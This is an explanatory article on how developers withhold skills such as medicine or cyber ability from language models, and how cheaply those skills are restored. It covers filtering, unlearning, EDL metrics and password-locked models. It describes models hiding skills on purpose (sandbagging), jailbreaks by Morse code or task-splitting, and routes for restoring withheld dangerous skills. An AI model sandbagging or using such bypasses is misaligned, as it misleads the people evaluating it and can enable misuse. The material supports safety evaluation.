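# Withheld AI skills and how cheaply they can be restored

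## What it means to withhold a skill from a model

To withhold a skill from an AI model is to build the model to be weak in a chosen subject and strong in others. A developer might want a model that helps with biology research but cannot help with a bioweapon, or one that repairs software but cannot break into it. Some unevenness is unplanned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because a system that answers graduate-level science questions may still fail at a basic task, and it tends to do worse in languages that are rare in its training data. A model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses is its *capability profile*, and a *withheld skill* is one that the developer has tried to keep out of that profile. How well this works depends a good deal on when in training the developer tries it.

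### How a model comes by its skills

A language model is a network of simple computing units. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. Training adjusts these numbers, which is how the model gains skills that nobody wrote in by hand.

Most of the adjusting happens in *pretraining*. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then computes the *loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The program changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across all the text. The model acquires skills as a by-product.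 For example, predicting medical text well takes some medical knowledge, so a model trained on enough of it learns medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Later training is usually smaller in scale. *Fine-tuning* continues training a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and the program strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers also add *scaffolding*, software that gives a model aids such as tools, memory, search and repeated attempts. Scaffolding improves results without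 changing the model's parameters.

Who can do any of this depends on who holds the parameters. Many companies keep them on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, and some let customers fine-tune the model on the company's terms. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and train further, and its developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. A person with a modest budget can therefore continue training where a company with a vast budget stopped, which causes much of the trouble with withheld skills.

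### Ways of withholding

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) aimed to build models that are bad at medicine but still good at biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous skills because they could not afford to train models large enough to show those skills. Medicine is also a demanding test because it overlaps with biology. A passage on how the kidney cleans the blood, for example, belongs to both subjects. Here, medicine is the *forget domain*, where performance should fall, and biology is part of the *retain domain*, where performance should stay the same.

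The earliest way to intervene is *data filtering*. The developer runs a classifier over the text collection, removes what it marks as medical, and pretrains on the rest. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and questions in the style of the American licensing exam. The models were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Filtering changes what a model can do because its parameters never adjust to the missing text. Some researchers go further and train against the forget domain during pretraining.

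A developer can also keep text about a skill in the training data but leave out practice at it. In medicine, the model would read textbooks in pretraining but get no diagnostic cases in reinforcement learning. The AI company Anthropic did something similar with computer security. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the company wrote that it had intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The model still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. Leaving out practice therefore withholds only the ability that the practice would have added.

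*Unlearning* comes after pretraining. The developer further trains a model that already knows medicine, aiming to damage its medical knowledge and spare the rest. This is meant to change what the model can do, but it is doubtful that it does. Rathi and Radford cite many studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning defeated current unlearning methods. Their explanation is that a trained network isn't organized in a way that lets anyone remove one skill cleanly.

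Refusal training teaches the model to decline medical questions. A developer can similarly train a model to hide a skill by answering badly on purpose. Both methods change the model's parameters, so they are easy to confuse with unlearning, but they leave the underlying knowledge in place. The usual evidence that the knowledge remains is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets past the refusal, since rewording a question cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. People have received competent answers by putting forbidden questions in Morse code or by splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces.

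The remaining option is to restrict access to the model without changing it. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers screen prompts to Fable 5 and flag those on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. The system then either refuses to answer or passes the prompt to a weaker model. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) opened three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, with advanced cyber capabilities and looser classifiers. Loosening a classifier involves no training, so any skill it uncovers was already in the model's parameters. A classifier on a company's server also can't screen prompts to a copy of the model running elsewhere.

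Developers combine these measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber skills relative to its other skills. It also blocked requests that pointed to high-risk uses, invited security professionals to apply for verified access, and kept a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on limited release. An outsider who gets a poor answer to a hacking question from such a system may be unable to tell which measure caused it.

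### Three conditions behind one low score

Suppose three models each score 25 per cent on a medical exam with four options per question, the score expected from blind guessing.

A model may have a *latent skill* in medicine, meaning that its parameters already support the skill but its ordinary answers do not show it. The cause could be refusal training, a habit of answering wrongly, or unfamiliarity with exam questions. *Elicitation* means bringing out such a skill by prompting, fine-tuning or tools. It can take very little effort because it only has to change how the model answers.

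Another model may once have had the skill and lost it through unlearning. Perhaps the network still represents diseases and drugs internally but can no longer use those representations to produce an answer. Fine-tuning on some medical text, or even on text about a related subject, might then restore the skill much faster than it could build the knowledge from nothing.

The third model never learned medicine, so someone who wants the skill has to *teach* it by adding knowledge that the parameters do not contain. Filtering aims to produce such a model but does not guarantee it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was trained on English documents with occasional scraps of French, and that researchers could still get some basic French out of it. Small amounts of medical text that remain after filtering might similarly give a model some basic medicine. A model that has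 learned biology also already has some of the knowledge that medicine requires.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent skill may perform the same on a test as a model that lacks the skill. A rising score during fine-tuning doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because both eliciting a latent skill and teaching a new one can improve results as the data grows. They propose measuring how much information fine-tuning writes into the model's parameters.

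Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on a mixture of multiple-choice questions before testing them, so the format is unlikely to have caused the low medical scores. They also compared each filtered model with an *unfiltered baseline*, a model of the same size and training length from which nothing was withheld. Without that comparison, a low score is weak evidence that filtering removed the skill. They dropped exams for their smaller models because even the unfiltered ones did too badly to show any effect.

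A more direct approach is to try to restore the skill and count what it takes. The data, compute or money needed to return a model to the level of the unfiltered baseline is its *recovery cost*, and *tamper resistance* is how high that cost stays against someone who has the weights. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made such a comparison, again with medicine withheld, on models of about one billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on medical research articles until its loss on such articles matched the baseline's:

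| How the developer withheld medicine | Rise in loss on medical questions, before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning tokens to match the baseline on medical articles |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before any fine-tuning, the unlearned model looked the worst at medicine and the suppressed model looked slightly better. But the unlearned model needed only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as the model with filtering alone, while the suppressed model needed about twenty times as much. Ranking the three models by initial weakness would therefore have misidentified the hardest one to restore. The models are small, and matching a loss on research articles is a lower bar than practising medicine, so the absolute figures are not a reliable guide to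 large systems.

### Why a developer would care

The idea of developing some skills before others has a history outside AI. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom argued that bans on commercially attractive technologies will probably be evaded, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and possibly in what order. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors first, and biological weapons as late as possible. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. They compare it to how governments have advanced low-emission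 technologies to curb climate change, and they identify defensive technologies, safety technologies and safer substitutes as candidates for early support. The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

Withholding a skill would let a developer apply this ordering inside a single model. For example, the model could help design vaccines without containing the knowledge most useful for a weapon. But if that knowledge is latent, the developer has released both skills and only labelled one of them unavailable. Donoway and colleagues note that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent skill with very little data and compute, whereas a skill that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Predictability helps with planning, because a developer who knows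 roughly how much data and compute it takes to restore a skill can estimate who could do it. A developer who has mistaken a latent skill for an absent one may learn of the error only after release, when it is too late to correct if the weights are open.

Withholding a skill may do some good even if the skill can be restored, because even a temporary gap might give people time to develop a defence. Glarou and Jaggi claim only to make unwanted knowledge harder to acquire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards from open-weight models, and it favours several imperfect layers of protection over reliance on any one. Bostrom allowed that imperfect enforcement is enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) holds that the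 approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology.

The strength of this reply depends on the harm. Where damage grows with the number of people who misuse a model, as with common fraud, an obstacle that stops nine in ten of them is worth having even if the tenth gets through. Bostrom's contrasting example was a self-replicating machine, for which a single breach could be fatal. Open-weight models complicate this, because one capable person can restore a skill and upload the result for people who could not have done it themselves. Hosting sites can take such copies down, which the Report describes as a significant barrier to casual users but a weak one to determined ones. If the fear is of a few determined people, restoring the skill has to be hard for them, not just for ordinary users.

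## How to tell a hidden skill from a missing one

A low test score isn't enough to determine whether a skill is latent or absent, because it only records how the model answered when asked in one particular way. *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation techniques, notes that people have sometimes brought out latent skills in models long after release.

Fine-tuning is more informative because it has to supply whatever the model lacks. If the model lacks only a habit, such as answering with a single letter, a few examples supply it and the score jumps. If it lacks thousands of facts, an example about one fact barely helps with questions about the others, so the score climbs slowly. The *learning curve*, a plot of the score or the loss against the number of examples, can therefore distinguish two models that started from the same score. For example, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in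 *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found that latent knowledge predicted how fast a model learned entries from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, during fine-tuning.

A bad fine-tuning run can also hide a skill. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on factual questions. Versions fine-tuned on 1,920 samples did up to 14 per cent worse than other fine-tuned versions. A score that stays flat or falls with more fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the skill is missing, unless the same training settings work on a model known to have it.

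### Comparing a model with the unfiltered baseline

The most direct way to state a recovery cost is as a number of fine-tuning examples or tokens:

recovery cost = the smallest n for which score(n) ≥ the baseline's score

Here score(n) is the model's score after fine-tuning on n examples. The number of examples needed is easy to interpret, but it applies only to one dataset, one set of training settings and one test. Better examples may reduce it. A model can also match the baseline on an exam and still lag behind it in the rest of the subject. Training on the same examples ten times instead of once takes ten times the compute but no more data, so it matters whether a researcher reports compute or data.

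Expressing the fine-tuning tokens needed to restore a skill as a share of pretraining tokens makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. But most pretraining text has nothing to do with the withheld skill. If medicine made up 1 per cent of the original collection, a fine-tuning set equal to 0.001 per cent of pretraining would be 0.1 per cent of the removed medical text. Both percentages are correct, but the first makes recovery look a hundred times easier.

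*Compute slowdown* expresses the gap in terms of pretraining:

compute slowdown = C ÷ C₀(L)

C is the compute used to pretrain the filtered model, L is that model's loss on text from the forget domain, and C₀(L) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. To find C₀(L), Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted loss against compute on log-log axes, and joined the points with straight lines. For their largest models, the slowdown, C/C₀(L), was over 7,000 when they removed individual medical tokens and about 30 when they removed whole documents.

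A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown is measured before any fine-tuning, so a large one doesn't mean that the skill is hard to restore. Rathi and Radford also caution that loss can overstate how well some token filtering works. Such filtering withholds the training signal that teaches a model to predict medical words, so loss on those words may rise more than medical ability falls. This is one reason they also tested their largest models with exams.

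### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues use *excess description length*, or EDL, to measure what fine-tuning adds to a model. It uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but with base-2 logarithms, so it is measured in bits. A model that guesses blindly on a four-choice question gives the right option a probability of one quarter, so its loss is 2 bits per answer. The loss is zero when the model is completely confident in the right answer.

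Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on n examples, one at a time, and records the model's loss on each example just before training on it. Call these losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on up to ℓₙ. Their sum is the loss that the model pays while it learns. After training, the tester measures R, the model's average loss on new questions of the same sort. Then:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × R

The tester may go over the examples many more times before measuring R, but only the losses at first sight enter the sum.

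To explain why this difference counts absorbed bits, Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of the starting model and an agreed recipe for training it. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. Rather than send Bob her finished model, which might take billions of bits, she sends the answers one by one, and both train their copies after each answer. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely messages, so an answer to which the model assigned probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to send, which is the model's loss on that answer. By the end, Alice has sent ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ bits and Bob has the same trained model as she does. Some of those bits did not improve the model's predictions, because n fresh answers would still take n × R bits to send. The parameters absorbed the remaining bits in a form that helps with new questions.

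Memorising answers doesn't raise the expected EDL. If Alice shuffles the answers at random, each one takes 2 bits to encode when the model first sees it. New answers still take 2 bits after training, however well the model has memorised the old ones, so the expected EDL is zero.

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how EDL behaves. In their model of elicitation, the learner already has several rules for answering and only has to find out which one applies. For instance, it might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with the number, another expression of the same value, or a remark that this is simple addition. If four rules are equally likely and each gives a different answer to the first example, encoding the correct answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and seeing it eliminates three of the rules. Later answers take no more bits to encode, so the EDL stays at 2 bits however many examples follow. The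 EDL *per example* therefore falls from the start: 2 bits, then 1, then two thirds.

Their model of teaching is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who draws coupons at random until the set is complete. A subject consists of K separate concepts, and each example concerns one of them at random. The loss is higher by an amount Δ if the model has never met the concept. After n examples, the expected share of concepts it has not met is about e⁻ᵘ, where u = n/K. During training the model pays the extra Δ once for each concept it meets, which comes to KΔ(1 − e⁻ᵘ). Afterwards, n new questions would still cost an extra nΔe⁻ᵘ, because some of them concern unmet concepts. The ordinary part of the loss cancels, which leaves:

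EDL = KΔ(1 − e⁻ᵘ) − nΔe⁻ᵘ = KΔ[1 − (1 + u)e⁻ᵘ]

To put invented numbers on this, suppose the subject is 1,000 drugs and each unfamiliar drug costs 2 extra bits:

| Examples | Drugs met | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 1,000 | 63% | 528 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1,790 | 83% | 1,068 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1,999 bits | 0.20 bits |

Training on the first hundred examples helps very little. The model uses about 190 extra bits on them, and it would still use 181 on a hundred new questions, because nine in ten of those concern drugs that the first hundred didn't cover. As coverage grows, each additional example helps more, up to a peak at about 1.79 examples per concept. After that, most examples repeat material already covered.

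Donoway and colleagues propose looking for this difference in shape. EDL per example should fall from the start in elicitation, but rise before it falls in teaching. They report both patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B.

EDL depends on the training recipe. A lower learning rate makes the model accumulate more loss before it improves, so comparisons must use the same recipe. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, and not reinforcement learning. Learning the answer format can also produce rapid early progress that looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the tokens that carry the answer.

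Another weakness, which matters more for dangerous skills, is that EDL averages over all the questions. If 1 question in 100 concerns the dangerous part of a subject, and fine-tuning lowers the loss by 2 bits on each of those, the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. EDL could therefore be small even when fine-tuning has restored the skill that the developer wanted to withhold. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring the dangerous part separately.

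### Counting trainable parameters

In an earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and co-authors limited how much of the model fine-tuning could change. They picked parameters at random, trained only those, and measured how much of the possible improvement followed:

gap recovered = (score with k trained parameters − starting score) ÷ (score after full fine-tuning − starting score)

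Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. In a model with a billion parameters, 10,000 is 0.001 per cent. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased. This pattern held across task formats, subjects, and model sizes and families, including reasoning models.

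These figures suggest elicitation because so few parameters can store very little new information. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 70 words of plain text. That is far too little for a medical course, but it might be enough to teach a model to answer in the form a test expects, which a model fresh from pretraining often fails to do. Some of the half that 100 parameters recovered may come from learning this form. The counts are also upper bounds on the minimum needed, since a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer.

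Success with a small update doesn't prove that the skill was latent. In *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), a language model with 1.7 billion parameters was given a novel task, recognising handwritten digits presented as text. It started at about chance but learned the task through several methods that train small add-on modules or a restricted set of weights. The number of parameters needed also varies by task, so a count means little without a comparison. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes an image model that needed more trainable dimensions to sort pictures into 100 classes than into 10, although the model's size hardly changed.

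Donoway and colleagues report that small updates begin to do worse than full fine-tuning when EDL exceeds roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation. In teaching, the threshold is 1 bit per parameter or higher. They describe these thresholds as observations that still lack a theoretical explanation.

### An invented example

Two hypothetical models, Fast and Slow, both score 25 per cent on a four-choice medical test. Fast reaches the unfiltered baseline's score of 70 per cent after 50 training examples, and Slow reaches it after 50,000. Each example is 200 tokens long, and the developer pretrained each model on 1 trillion tokens.

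For the compute slowdown, suppose each model took 10²¹ operations to pretrain and has a loss of 3.0 on medical text before fine-tuning. An unfiltered model trained with 10¹⁷ operations has a loss of 3.6, and one trained with 10¹⁹ has a loss of 2.5. On logarithmic axes, 3.0 is halfway between these losses, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ operations. The slowdown for both models is therefore 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁸, or 1,000.

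Calculating EDL requires assumptions about the models' confidence. Here, each model starts by giving every option a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 2 bits. At the end, it gives its preferred option 70 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each, and its preferred option is right 70 per cent of the time. Its loss is then 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 3.32, or about 1.36 bits. If the loss falls in a straight line from 2 to 1.36, the average loss during learning is 1.68 bits.

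| Measure | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to match the baseline | 50 | 50,000 |
| Tokens to match the baseline | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.000001% | 0.001% |
| Compute slowdown before fine-tuning | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss paid while learning | 84 bits | 84,000 bits |
| Loss that remains, over as many new questions | 68 bits | 68,000 bits |
| Excess description length | 16 bits | 16,000 bits |

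The compute slowdown cannot distinguish the models, because they differ only in how they respond to fine-tuning. EDL per example cannot distinguish them either, because this illustration gives their curves the same shape, which makes it 0.32 bits for both. Total EDL does distinguish them, and a series of runs on datasets of different sizes would too.

The thresholds per parameter indicate roughly how small an update each model would need. Fast would need about 160 to 1,600 trainable parameters for its 16 bits, and Slow would need up to about 16,000 parameters for its 16,000 bits. The models differ a thousandfold in examples but only about ten- to a hundredfold in parameters, so a researcher who reports that one skill is "a hundred times more latent" than another should specify the unit.

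### The never-trained control

Fast may have needed only 50 examples for reasons other than a latent skill that Slow lacked. The test may be easy to learn, or the examples may closely resemble the test questions. A model that reads well in general might also learn the subject quickly with no prior knowledge of it. In all of these cases, the tester would mistake new learning for the recovery of a hidden skill.

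Researchers can test this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the skill. This *never-trained control* should match Fast in size, design and the rest of its training, and it should already be able to use the answer format. If the control also reaches 70 per cent after 50 examples, Fast's speed is no evidence of a hidden skill. If the control needs 50,000 examples, Fast almost certainly kept something that the control lacks. If it needs 500, that would suggest Fast kept enough to learn from a tenth as many examples.

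The control shows how quickly a model learns the subject from nothing. The unfiltered baseline can't serve as the control because it shows how good the model could have been. For a model that has undergone unlearning, the natural control is a model pretrained on filtered data. A control for the filtered model itself is harder to find, because filters miss some text and related subjects overlap. One option is to fine-tune on made-up facts of similar difficulty, which no pretraining text could have contained.

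A proper control means pretraining a second model, which few can afford at the largest scale, so researchers use substitutes, such as smaller models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters. The same kind of training produced small or negative gains in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the 29 solutions don't contain the skill by themselves, but weaker evidence that the large model already had it, since a larger model may learn more from the same examples.

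Donoway and colleagues ran the control in reverse. They took a task that a model had to learn from scratch and first taught the model the underlying skill, such as multiplication, in a different notation. The task then behaved like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. They also shuffled the answers, and EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. Shuffling shows that EDL doesn't just measure training effort, but it can't show whether a skill was latent, because it leaves nothing to teach or elicit. Teaching the skill in advance is the stronger test because the experimenters know which skill the model already had.

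### Two kinds of learning or one scale

The argument that hidden and missing skills differ in kind is based on how much more information it takes to teach a missing skill, and on the shape of the curves. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, finds that a few bits in a single example can often bring out much of a model's maximum performance when the skill is hidden. Teaching a missing skill to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The paper's controlled experiments also link these patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

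Models can know part of a subject, which makes the distinction harder to draw. Suppose the model in the drug example already knows 900 of the 1,000 drugs. Every term in the EDL formula then shrinks to a tenth, so the maximum falls from 2,000 bits to 200. But EDL per example still rises at first and still peaks at about 1,790 examples. The total is much closer to elicitation than it is for a model that knows no drugs, yet the curve still has the shape of learning something new. There is no natural border between elicitation and learning as the number of known drugs goes from none to all of them.

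Real fine-tuning probably mixes the two as well. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* treats the training that follows pretraining mainly as elicitation and accepts that a few samples can change a model a lot, but it rejects calling this training "superficial". Its example is a base model that starts to write out a full chain of reasoning after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Whether that model has gained a skill or learned to use the skills it had depends partly on what counts as a single skill. *Bits That Count* also allows for mixtures, since it refers to the "predominant" learning mechanism.

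It therefore seems better to describe how much a model lacks on a scale from elicitation to teaching. The two names are still useful for forecasting, because a short trial shows most of what a longer run would achieve near the elicitation end but can badly understate it near the teaching end. In the drug case, someone who stopped after 100 examples would have seen 0.09 bits of progress per example and might have given up, although the average over 1,790 examples is more than six times higher. Testers can guard against this by fine-tuning on several dataset sizes and checking whether progress per example is still rising at the largest.

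## Skills deliberately locked behind a password

Testing a method for eliciting hidden skills requires a model that is known to have a skill it doesn't show. Researchers know of few natural cases, so they train *password-locked models*, which do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The score with the password shows how well the model can do the task, and the score without it shows what an outsider would see. A method has elicited the skill if it closes that gap without using the password.

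Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced these models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a skill as hidden from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know the prompt. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, it could ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

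### Building the lock

In the code-writing experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues started with Deepseek-7B-Coder, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on GPT-4's solutions to make it as good at coding as possible. They then fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate that copy, which it could do only poorly. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Deepseek on answers from both models. This copy learned to give the strong answers when the prompt began and ended with the password, and Pythia's answers otherwise.

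The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four in five prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." The model therefore had to recognise one phrase rather than treat every odd sentence as the password.

They repeated this with three other tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model with the lock | Weak model it imitated | Good answers used for unlocking |
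|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

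Locking, unlocking and final testing each used a separate set of problems, so a model could not regain its score by memorising the unlocking examples. The MMLU prompts also included one example question with its correct answer. Training taught the locked model to answer badly despite this example, so an example in the prompt would not unlock it.

### Unlocking with a few good answers

The simplest attempt to restore the skills was supervised fine-tuning on good answers without the password, with many passes over the same few examples. On tasks that require long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Krasheninnikov (2024), a co-author, says in his talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that eight examples restored most of the performance on MATH.

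MMLU took a few hundred examples because, according to Krasheninnikov, each one contributes only about one token of information. The correct letter out of four carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, far too little to hold the facts required for an exam across many subjects. The model must already have had those facts. The larger number of examples therefore reflects how little each one contains and doesn't show that the MMLU skill was better hidden.

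The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, they outperformed Llama but often scored far lower than they did with the password. More of the same answers didn't help. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which GPT-4, fine-tuned on answers from the much weaker GPT-2, did better than GPT-2. One hypothesis is that such training makes concepts from pretraining more prominent without adding new ones.

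A tester with mediocre examples can therefore get a steady but misleading score for a withheld skill. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3. To measure the model's skills in weapons-related subjects and computer security, Anthropic fine-tuned it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Good demonstrations can also be hard for a model to imitate. On the code-explanation task, training on the reference explanations left a large performance gap, but training on explanations from the strong copy of the same model nearly closed it. Answers in a style the model can easily imitate may therefore restore a skill better than the best answers available.

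As a check, the experimenters also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak answers. This slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, although it should have had no effect. The gain was small next to the gain from good demonstrations, so it can't explain the main results, but it suggests that disturbing the parameters can partly restore a locked skill without showing the model a better answer.

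*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this more directly, using a version of Mistral 7B locked on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Adding small random numbers to the parameters raised the locked model's score in each of five runs with different random seeds. The same noise did not raise the score when the prompt included the password. Random numbers contain no knowledge of biology or chemistry, so the improvement can only have come from what was already in the model. A plausible explanation is that the lock depended on finer adjustments to the parameters than the knowledge did.

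### Demonstrations from another subject

Someone trying to restore a forbidden skill may have no examples of it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one subject and tested the models on other subjects. On MATH, training on one kind of problem or one level of difficulty fully unlocked the others. They also locked a single model on both code and mathematics, and demonstrations in one unlocked the other. On MMLU, transfer varied by subject, but the model usually recovered about as much as it did when trained on examples from every subject.

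They then gave each subject its own password, which they thought might stop the transfer. Unlocking one subject still unlocked the others about as well as before. This is weaker evidence that separate passwords don't help than it seems, because the separate locks worked less well. The models did better without the password and worse with it than before, especially where the subjects were hard to tell apart. They think "correct answers" in general remained a more prominent idea inside the model than "correct answers in biology".

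The lock also spread to a subject that the experimenters had left out of the locking data. The model performed badly on it too, and unlocking that subject took about as many demonstrations as usual.

In another variation, the language of the problem served as the password. A model was trained to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to restore the skill in Spanish, although the data used to lock it had contained none.

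This matters to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model but screens their data for dangerous material. If the model only hides a skill, training on harmless demonstrations from a related subject might restore it, and the screen would let those demonstrations through. A skill that depends on missing facts should be harder to restore this way, since algebra solutions don't teach virology facts.

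### Rewards in place of demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning depends on someone supplying good answers. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that if none of the demonstrations show the wanted behaviour, the training loss gives no signal for discovering it. Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations as long as someone can recognise a good answer.

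Greenblatt and colleagues gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. In *expert iteration*, the model answered 640 problems, and they trained it on the best 64 answers, picking at random among ties. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 graded answers. They also used *iterated DPO*, in which the model writes two answers to each problem and training makes the better one more likely. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining code if the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start with.

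The locked model's initial accuracy matters because a reward can only strengthen an answer that the model has already produced. If the model gets 5 per cent of problems right, a round of 640 answers would contain about 32 correct ones. Half of the 64 training examples would then be correct, and the next round would start from a better model. If it gets 1 problem in 10,000 right, only about one round in sixteen would contain a correct answer, and over 50 rounds the model would train on roughly 3 correct answers and 3,197 wrong ones.

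The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Pythia-1B is very bad at MATH, and models locked to imitate it recovered less through reinforcement learning than those locked to imitate the larger Pythia-7B. When the locked behaviour was a stream of random tokens, reinforcement learning could not begin to recover the skill. But training on a few good demonstrations still removed the same kinds of lock, so the failures show a limit of reinforcement learning, not a missing skill. Fine-tuning first on a small number of middling answers often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps.

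Even the weak starting points may have made the skills easier to restore than they would otherwise be. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each weak model to imitate the strong one, which left traces of good answers that training with a reward could reinforce. A model that hides a skill for other reasons might not produce any good answers to reinforce.

More recently, *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) gave a strong model a weaker model's wrong drafts during reinforcement learning. The drafts led the strong model to try approaches it would not otherwise have explored, but didn't teach it correct solutions. The paper attributes the gains to reasoning ability that was already dormant in the strong model. It notes that a different setup would be needed for tasks beyond the model's reach, or for tasks that need much longer reasoning than the 4,096 tokens allowed.

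### Harder locks

Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, so a lock added that way might be unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with 18 million parameters on a toy task. Each problem consisted of four digits and the names of functions, drawn from a set of 32, to apply to them in turn. Without the password, half of the 32 functions left the digits unchanged.

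Some of these models learned the task first and were then fine-tuned to lock it behind a password. Others were trained with the lock from the start, and unlocking them to the same extent took two to four times as much data. Fine-tuned locks were also harder to remove when they had been trained on more data. But a small number of demonstrations still unlocked every model.

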